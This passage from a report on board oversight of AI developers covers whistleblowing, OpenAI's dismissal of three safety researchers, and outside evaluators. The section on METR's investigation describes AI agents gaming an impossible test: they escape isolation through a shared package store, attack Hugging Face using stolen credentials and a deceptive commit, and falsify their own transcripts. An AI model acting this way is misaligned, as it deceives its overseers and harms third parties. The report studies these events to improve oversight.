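A separate part of SB 53 forbids retaliation for protected disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or fix the problem. If an employee shows that such a disclosure probably contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

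A director of the employing company probably counts as a person with authority. It is less clear whether Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee do, because they are directors of the OpenAI Foundation but only observers at the company. An employee who wrote only to them might have to argue that the Foundation's control of the company gives its directors that authority.

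The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers, most of them from OpenAI, had signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, calling for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. California's law provides something like the first two channels, but none to an independent organisation.

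### The channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to take complaints about that officer to one or more directors. The officer regularly updates the board on substantial breaches and overall trends.

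This channel is broader than California's in one respect, because employees can report a missed evaluation even if they don't believe it endangers the public. But most complaints go first to an executive. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on that role in 2024, so the person receiving complaints about safety procedures also had a senior role in research. The EU code of practice discourages combining the two.

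The same policy limits the agreements Anthropic can ask staff to sign. A clause against criticising the company must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. This matters mostly for former staff, whom a director might want to call.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Raising Concerns Policy. Under the Preparedness Framework, any employee can use this policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with how OpenAI applies it. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct violations it confirms. The framework does not set out a separate route to directors for complaints about OpenAI's leadership, whereas Anthropic's policy provides one for complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer. California's quarterly rule partly fills that gap for the staff and concerns that the statute covers.

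### Internal audit and the three lines

All these channels depend on an employee who is willing to complain, but internal auditors can look for problems before anyone complains. Jonas Schuett's proposal for AI developers uses the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks as part of that work. The second is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks how well the other two are working and usually reports through the board's audit committee.

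At an AI developer, the first line would include the researchers who train a model and the executive in charge of its launch. The second would include a risk team that decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Both lines answer to management. An internal auditor would ask whether the tests could have detected the danger, whether the company followed its safety framework and whether the board's papers matched the underlying records.

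Schuett expects three benefits from internal audit. Auditors could find risk management practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the current risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. This last role makes internal audit a useful complement to a hotline, because an employee with only a vague worry could mention it to an auditor, who could check the records without revealing who prompted the check.

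He also describes three limits. Internal audit creates friction because busy researchers have to explain their work to people who were not involved in it. Senior managers can capture the auditors by influencing their careers or what they examine. The benefits also depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices, which is difficult in a field whose best practices are still changing.

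The board can reduce the risk of capture by deciding for itself who leads the audit team, what that person earns and what the team examines each year. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, which Anthropic chose, does not. Even a company that has one may use it mostly to check its accounts.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

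On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on subjects a safety committee would want to hear about. Korbak had studied why it had become harder to monitor the written reasoning of models like Astra, and was the technical contact for METR, the research group investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

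A week after the first report, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They gave their account of the dismissals and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

Korbak has said that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his reply, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it, and he tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

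Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own, and she said that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni's case is the most relevant to the board. The letter describes him as working on the agreement between companies "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". He also kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni has said he believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

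OpenAI rejects that explanation. It said in a public statement on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. An internal memo from a research leader praised the three researchers' work and also denied retaliation.

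An OpenAI spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct by three fired safety researchers that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. But OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects staff who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. It also did not say who carried out its investigation.

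The two sides' accounts are partly compatible. OpenAI may have had clear general rules on confidential information but no clear rule on what an employee could tell METR during an unprecedented investigation. In that case, Korbak could have broken a policy while believing he was following it. Whether his dismissal was fair would depend on what he shared and whether anyone had warned him, and neither side has published the messages.

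### The board-level memo and the committee's silence

The letter also mentions rumours inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". The three researchers wrote that OpenAI had never raised this allegation with them, so they had no chance to answer what they believed was a mistaken assumption. They denied a separate rumour that they were the source for an article in The Information about models that would be harder to monitor.

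OpenAI has not publicly given the memo as a reason for the dismissals, and the letter does not explain who wrote it, what it contained or who allegedly shared it. The phrase could refer to a rumour that somebody passed a confidential board paper to outsiders, which OpenAI would have good reason to investigate because executives write less frankly when they expect a leak. It could also mean that an employee was rumoured to have sent a memo to directors without permission, and dismissing someone for that would punish the kind of contact that boards need.

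In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner's alleged leak was a planning document he had sent to outside researchers for comment. He later said that he had shared a memo about weak security with board members after a major security incident, and that the company had given him an official warning for it. He also said that OpenAI told him when it dismissed him that the memo was a major reason. OpenAI denied that raising concerns with the board had led to his departure.

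In both cases, OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher who had talked to directors and outsiders, and gave confidentiality as the reason. This pattern is worrying but does not prove retaliation. People who often talk to directors and outside experts have more chances to break confidentiality rules, so some such dismissals would occur even at a company that welcomed criticism.

The Safety and Security Committee does not appear to have replied to the letter publicly. It may have replied privately, and it has reason not to comment on a personnel dispute it might have to review. But its members are unusually well placed to check parts of the account. The directors who dealt with Balesni know whether they supported his work. The committee could also ask OpenAI's leadership for the investigation report, the policies in force on the relevant dates, Korbak's messages to METR and Wang's request to the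 IT department. These records should support the company's case if it is as clear as the company claims.

### Confidentiality and the fear of speaking

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control what its staff share. Details of how models escaped from a test environment could help an attacker or a later model repeat the escape. An employee who reads an executive's e-mail without permission may see other people's medical or other personal information. And if each researcher decided alone what to send outside, executives would probably let fewer people see sensitive results, which would leave directors with fewer knowledgeable employees to ask.

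OpenAI may also have legal or privacy reasons not to discuss individual employees, so its refusal to give details is weak evidence of whether it acted fairly. One piece of evidence supports its claim that staff may speak out. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. But it is safer to oppose the company's general direction as part of a large group than to tell a director that a particular executive's report is wrong.

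The letter argues that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else. The main danger for a board is that these people stop reporting what they see. Suppose twelve people know about a serious flaw in an evaluation and each has a 20% chance of telling a director. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, the chance that a director hears falls to about 46%. When only two people know, it falls from 36% to about 10%. Directors are therefore most likely to lose information about small, secret projects, which are also the hardest to learn about in other ways. The real drop could be larger, because a public dismissal frightens everyone at once.

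Nobody has measured how many OpenAI employees have become quieter, but the complaint is not new. Fortune reported in 2024 that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. A company has more reason to control publication than warnings to its own board. At another developer, Elon Musk's xAI, a former engineer alleges in a lawsuit that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

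OpenAI's directors particularly need staff to be candid with them. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. These are allegations, and a company may tell its board more than it tells a state that is investigating it. Still, a director who wanted to check that the board had a complete list would have good reason to ask the engineers who handled the incidents. If those engineers had reasonable cause to believe that the incidents revealed a catastrophic danger, SB 53 might protect them for answering.

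The statute might not have protected Korbak for talking to METR, which is not on its list of recipients. The letter contains no claim that any of the three had made a protected disclosure. They worked in the less formal way described in the letter as normal at OpenAI, and that depends on everyone knowing what is allowed.

Anyone who wants clear rules therefore has reason to support one of the researchers' own requests, that OpenAI set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI can do this without discussing anyone's dismissal. The rules could specify which facts staff may share, who can approve exceptions and how quickly that person must answer. They should also state that any employee may contact a member of the Safety and Security Committee about safety without asking permission, using a secure system so that nobody has to send sensitive files by ordinary e-mail.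 OpenAI told staff in a memo that it agreed with the letter's recommendations, so it should have little objection in principle.

Clear rules will not help much if executives alone judge who has broken them. The Facebook privacy order dealt with this by letting only a board committee dismiss the company's privacy compliance officers. Giving every safety researcher that protection would be excessive, and would make it hard to remove someone who was careless with secrets. A narrower rule would require OpenAI, before dismissing anyone who evaluates dangerous capabilities or investigates an incident, to notify the committee and let that person give their account privately to one of its members. The company could cut off the employee's access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

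## Independent technical advisers and directors with technical expertise

An employee may worry about losing their job for telling directors that a test stopped too early. An outside expert has less to fear, but can examine only what the company agrees to show. At AI developers, management usually decides what the expert sees and tends to see the expert's report before anyone else.

An independent technical adviser examines technical evidence for the board. The table compares this role with three others that people easily confuse with it.

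| Expert | Who pays | Who sets the questions | What the expert can see | Who reads the unedited report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser hired by the board | The company, on the directors' instructions | The directors | Whatever the directors can obtain | The directors |
| Evaluator invited by management | The company or the evaluator's donors | Management, often after negotiation | What management allows | Management |
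| Government tester | Taxpayers | The agency | What the developer agrees to or the law requires | The agency and usually management |
| Director who is an expert | The company, through a director's fee | The director | What the board receives, plus what the director requests | The director reads other people's reports |

Boards seem to have made little use of their own advisers. When OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, it said it would keep consulting two outside experts: Rob Joyce, a former homeland security adviser to Donald Trump, and John Carlin, a former Justice Department official (Gulf News, *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*). Both knew more about security than about measuring what a model can do. There is no public sign that the committee has since hired anyone to check evaluations on its behalf. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is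 the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve outside reviewers.

Most outside testing goes through management. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI says that outside testers protect it against confirming its own beliefs, which is a good reason to invite them. OpenAI has worked with METR, Apollo Research (which studies whether models deceive their developers) and government institutes in the US and UK. It publishes their findings where it considers this possible and relevant, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

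Outside testers usually work under restrictive terms. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR 2026). A director who read only the published version would see only what management had cleared. In the hypothetical company, an outside tester on these terms would have reported to the same executives who left the suggestion of more testing out of the board's paper.

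### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR got much better access a month later. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test in July 2026, and many of those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

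The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a store of software packages and found they could leave messages in it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the data they were meant to steal, but they held back because they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their logs and disqualify them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently for clues about how the scorer worked.

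Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research carried out the investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth to nine of its researchers. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, for which it supplied about 285 transcripts recording what the agents did and wrote in their reasoning. Its staff had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much else had happened. They noted this limitation in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice and added a much broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that their transcripts covered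 the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board.

Directors could ask for the same check in any investigation. It measures how much the investigators have not seen by comparing the transcripts with a second set of records, and it does not require anyone to interpret the transcripts.

METR could not question or rerun the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. METR could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search them itself. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious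 change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but was not confident that it would have detected them.

METR's most important finding for directors is that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and at least 96 transcripts contained outputs an agent had faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. Still, a director who distrusts a manager's summary would naturally ask for the raw log, and METR's work shows that a capable model may have altered the log too.

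### What OpenAI left out of scope

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the dates and requested the question on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also excluded attacks on other targets, although the agents had compromised credentials on four more platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

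A board deciding whether to resume training would want answers to most of the excluded questions, and it could get them only from management. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, because some agents received rewards after exploiting their environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one agent that broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit. The finding about training was probably the most important one about the causes of the attack, but METR had no mandate to check it and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the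 company hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but they too were working for the company under investigation.

METR also wrote a private report to OpenAI, with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work, and METR could indicate where a removal mattered to its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee had good reason to read the private report because it was overseeing OpenAI's investigation. However, METR names the recipient only as OpenAI, and the published terms did not entitle the committee to a copy.

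One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees. The comparison is fair on scope, since no airline can exclude its own maintenance from a crash inquiry, but the investigation was more useful than the comparison suggests. OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way and widened their access when they complained, so they learned a great deal that no outsider would otherwise have known.

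### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, whereas ordinary evaluators usually get a nearly finished model and have to work to a deadline.

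Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. In October Anthropic also admitted a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was working with SecureBio and talking to several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

METR's terms at Anthropic are the more generous of those made public so far. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can remove only narrow kinds of information agreed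 in advance, such as customers' data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compared the researchers to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, although banks, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask their examiners to leave.

OpenAI moved more slowly. On 22 September it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delaying publication makes sense because a published weakness can help an attacker, but a safety committee needs to know about the weakness while it is still unfixed.

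After OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR, he and two colleagues feared that the company would use the dismissals to end or narrow its work with outsiders. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* a pilot with four organisations, including METR, so that relationship continued.

- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
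- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models have tried to undermine human control, and whether training rewarded it.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

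METR's and Apollo's assignments cover some of what OpenAI excluded from the Hugging Face investigation, but the assessors' access is much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

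Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule is partly reasonable because employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, but OpenAI can also decline to confirm a true statement. If it does, Apollo may disclose the refusal, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as essential to the agreement.

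Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

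For a board, though, Transluce has the best terms of the four. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes with OpenAI about access or redactions directly to the committee. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the directors will learn things about those models that the public will not. OpenAI still approves the individual evaluators and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Directors can therefore learn what access was refused from someone other than the executives who refused it. Work was due to start in early December, so it is too early to know how well the arrangement works.

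Google's published practice is closer to conventional testing before release. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, Google said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside firms including Apollo. In reports on earlier Gemini models, it said outside groups chose their own methods within an assigned subject and then sent their findings to Google. The testers therefore had some freedom over the questions, but their findings went to Google's managers and not directly to Alphabet's directors.

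### Clinical trials and nuclear plants

Medicine has a well-established way to keep people who want a product to succeed from controlling the evidence about it. In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results while the trial is running. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, pays the members but doesn't see the results they review. A separate statistician compares how patients on the drug and the other patients are doing, and sends the figures straight to the committee. The members discuss the figures in a closed session, then tell the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

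In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, on about 15,000 patients. On 30 November its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that it would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later the trial's monitoring board, whose members had no commercial interest in the drug, told Pfizer that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial that day. Kindler had not misled anyone, because he could not have seen the figures the board had.

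The committee's charter makes its independence practical by setting, before the trial starts, which figures the committee will receive, when it will receive them and how strong the evidence for stopping must be. The evidence standard reduces the risk of false alarms. If a drug has no effect and a committee applies the usual 5% test of statistical significance at each of five reviews, the chance that at least one review wrongly shows an effect is about 14%, so charters usually require stronger evidence at early reviews. The rules also protect the committee from pressure, since a sponsor cannot easily dispute a standard it accepted before anyone had seen the results.

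An AI developer could copy the way a trial's statistician reports directly to the committee. An evaluator outside the launch team would send each test result, with the number of attempts and the time limit, straight to the safety committee on agreed dates. Hiding the results from the developer would be harder and often unwise, because its engineers need to know about a dangerous ability to contain it. As a partial measure, an outside evaluator could keep a set of tests secret so that nobody at the company could train a model to pass them. No charter can settle how to interpret the results, however. Everyone agrees on how to count deaths in a drug trial, but experts still argue about whether a model's success in a simulated network means that it could attack a real one.

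A US nuclear plant typically has a safety review board that includes people from other plants, retired executives and former regulators. Members visit several times a year, read fault reports, walk around the plant and question the staff. Licence conditions long used by the US regulator allowed only a minority of the members at a meeting to have direct responsibility for running the plant. Repeat visits let members see whether managers fixed what they criticised last time, and many members know which questions managers find awkward because they have run reactors themselves.

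These boards usually report to a senior nuclear executive, so the company's directors may hear about their findings second-hand. The boards can also miss serious problems. Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, had a review board while leaking boric acid corroded a football-sized hole almost through the steel lid of its reactor, which workers found in March 2002. The plant prepares much of what visitors see during a few days on site, and managers at Davis-Besse had for years put off the cleaning and inspection that would have exposed the damage.

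The nuclear model would be hard for AI developers to copy. An engineer from another utility can inspect a reactor without learning much that would hurt its owner, since the two plants seldom compete directly. Anthropic and OpenAI do compete, so a researcher from one could hardly spend a week reading the other's training records. AI developers would instead have to recruit former employees after a waiting period, or people like METR's staff who have worked inside several companies.

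Companies pay for the expert review systems in both medicine and the nuclear industry, and neither system depends on its members having no ties to the company. The medical system protects how evidence reaches the experts, while the nuclear system relies on the experts' experience and repeated visits. An AI developer's safety committee could combine these approaches if one adviser received the test results directly and returned every quarter.

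### When the expert is also a director

Independence, access and expertise are hard to find in one person. People learn to evaluate frontier models mostly by working at frontier developers, where they receive shares, make friends and meet possible future employers. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI to work on similar problems. An outsider without these ties is easier to trust but may not know what to look for, and would need more help from staff to find it.

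Paul Christiano sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee while working for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government. He has technical expertise and, as a committee member, fairly good access to information, but the recusal that the OpenAI Foundation announced keeps him out of CAISI's model evaluations.

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased OpenAI model and finds that it can disable the software monitoring it. CAISI sends its results to OpenAI's managers, who tell the committee that government testers "raised some issues with monitoring". Christiano may not ask a colleague at CAISI what that phrase means, but as a committee member he can ask OpenAI for the document CAISI sent. His government experience helps the committee most in cases like this, where he would know that such a document probably existed and roughly what it should contain.

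Even with the recusal, OpenAI could benefit from seeming to have a government expert's approval of its models. If Christiano voted to delay a release, managers might wonder whether he had heard something in his government job. The committee could reduce both problems by recording the evidence behind each decision, which would show what he relied on.

Christiano cannot replace an adviser. A committee member has perhaps a few days a month, while six Apollo employees will need four months for part of OpenAI's work. He also votes on releases, so it would be awkward for him to run a test and then judge whether it was good enough. But he can notice that an adviser's report omits the time limit. An adviser and an expert director are therefore more useful together than alone.

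### Scarcity, leaks, capture and deference

Few people can do this work. Three people investigated the largest known incident of its kind, and METR now has commitments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If every board hired its own adviser, the boards might take evaluators away from the organisations that inform everyone else. Anthropic and Accenture's spending may increase the number of qualified people over five years, but not in time for a committee that must decide about a model this winter. In the meantime, a board could employ a good statistician or an experienced accident investigator for the parts of the job that do not require knowledge of AI, such as tracing a random sample of records.

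Wider access also creates more chances for leaks and accidents. An outsider who knows how agents escaped from a test environment could reveal the method by mistake. Outside testers sometimes have weaker security than the developer. OpenAI disclosed that a partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a supposedly isolated test and let models reach the internet. Having outsiders work on company premises and devices, as OpenAI's new assessors will, removes much of this risk. An adviser who reports only to the board poses less risk than one who publishes, but the public then learns nothing from the adviser's work.

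Capture is a harder problem. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, which gives it an interest in models looking safe. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor could lose a lucrative sale by offending a client that might buy it.

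Refusing payment does not fully solve this, because access is valuable too. METR acknowledged that during the Hugging Face investigation its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A board could weaken the incentive by hiring the adviser directly, for a fixed term of several years that managers could not cut short. The adviser would then have to stay on good terms with the directors instead of the executives. That is an improvement, although directors who have publicly supported a chief executive may not want bad news either.

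The last danger is that once a board has an expert, its other members may stop thinking about the subject. Because the law protects directors who rely on experts, they have little reason to resist. Suppose a committee of five has to decide whether a model is safe to release, and each member judges correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently and follow the majority, they will be right about 84% of the time. If they all follow one expert who is right 80% of the time, they will do slightly worse. But if each of the five voters were right only 60% of the time, the majority would be right about 68% of the time, and deferring to the expert would be much better.

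Lay directors can thus reasonably defer to an expert colleague on questions they can hardly judge themselves, such as whether a test measures deception, but it is a mistake to defer on questions any careful director can judge, such as whether a manager answered the question or why a test ended early. OpenAI's committee has some protection against too much deference because two of its members are AI researchers, Christiano and the chair, Zico Kolter, who may disagree with each other. A committee with only one such expert could ask its other members to write down their questions before the expert speaks.

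## Shareholder proposals on AI oversight at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Shareholders of some companies much larger than OpenAI have asked for a board committee with written responsibility for AI, a more basic request than an expert director. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all develop advanced AI, and their shares trade publicly, so investors can put such requests to a vote.

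A shareholder proposal is a request that an investor places on the agenda of a company's annual meeting. Under US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, holding $2,000 worth of shares for three years is enough to submit one. The company prints the proposal, usually with the board's reasons for opposing it, in the proxy statement it sends to shareholders before the vote. Most proposals are advisory, because company law leaves management to the board. Directors can ignore an advisory proposal even if it wins a majority, though they may lose votes at their own re-election. Unlike a demand to inspect records, a proposal gives the shareholder no access to documents.

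### Who oversees AI at the four companies

Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the committee oversees the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. It receives regular updates from managers, can ask them for information, and can investigate with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. Like every committee of Alphabet's board, it can hire outside advisers at the company's expense without management's consent. OpenAI has published nothing as clear about its Safety and Security Committee.

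However, the published list of the committee's responsibilities does not mention AI. The board says the committee covers AI-related risks "as needed". The committee met once in 2025, while the Audit Committee met 13 times. Both committees have the same three members, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington, so the new committee gave Alphabet no additional directors to oversee risk.

Alphabet gives only a general description of what its directors learn. Managers assess risks across the company every year, and the full board, which met eight times in 2025, regularly discusses AI strategy. This description does not commit managers to showing directors the test results for any particular model.

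At Microsoft, the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee oversees the company's work on responsible AI. SHARE (2026), a Canadian organisation that helps investors press companies on social issues, lists Microsoft and Meta among the companies that have given a board committee responsibility for AI. Amazon is not among its examples, and in 2024 Amazon's board opposed a proposal to create such a committee. Where a committee has this job, investors learn only whom to hold responsible, not whether its members see an evaluation or a one-line summary of it.

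Large American companies are disclosing more about AI oversight. ISS-Corporate, which advises companies on governance, found that about 32% of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in 2024 and about 20% had a director with AI expertise. The accounting firm EY found that in 2025, 48% of the Fortune 100 companies it studied named AI among the risks their boards oversee, up from 16% a year earlier, and 40% had assigned AI oversight to a committee, up from 11%. The share that mentioned AI when describing directors' qualifications rose from 26% to 44%. These studies count what companies write, so a company can improve its result by adding a sentence to its proxy statement. A director with "AI expertise" may have run a business that uses AI without ever reading an evaluation of an AI model.

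### From a test at Google to Alphabet's board

Google DeepMind, the Alphabet division that develops the Gemini models, has a published procedure for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A finding passes through these steps:

1. Before a new model's first release outside Google, staff run "early warning" evaluations to see how close it is to a critical level.
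2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, staff analyse the danger and prepare a response plan.
3. If the model reaches the critical level itself, staff apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case to support their conclusion.
4. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum decides whether to approve the release, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

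The published documents do not make clear what happens above the forum. In the framework, Google DeepMind promises "escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight", and it sends its yearly review of the framework to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not identify. The February 2025 version was more specific, naming three internal councils that could approve a response plan. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique on Substack, calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment.

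Some of Alphabet's directors meet senior managers in the AGI Futures Council, which advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), including priorities for technical safety. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Directors on the council can question executives without waiting for a board paper. But the council complements Alphabet's launch reviews and is not described as a stage in them, so a director could attend every council meeting and never hear about a disputed test.

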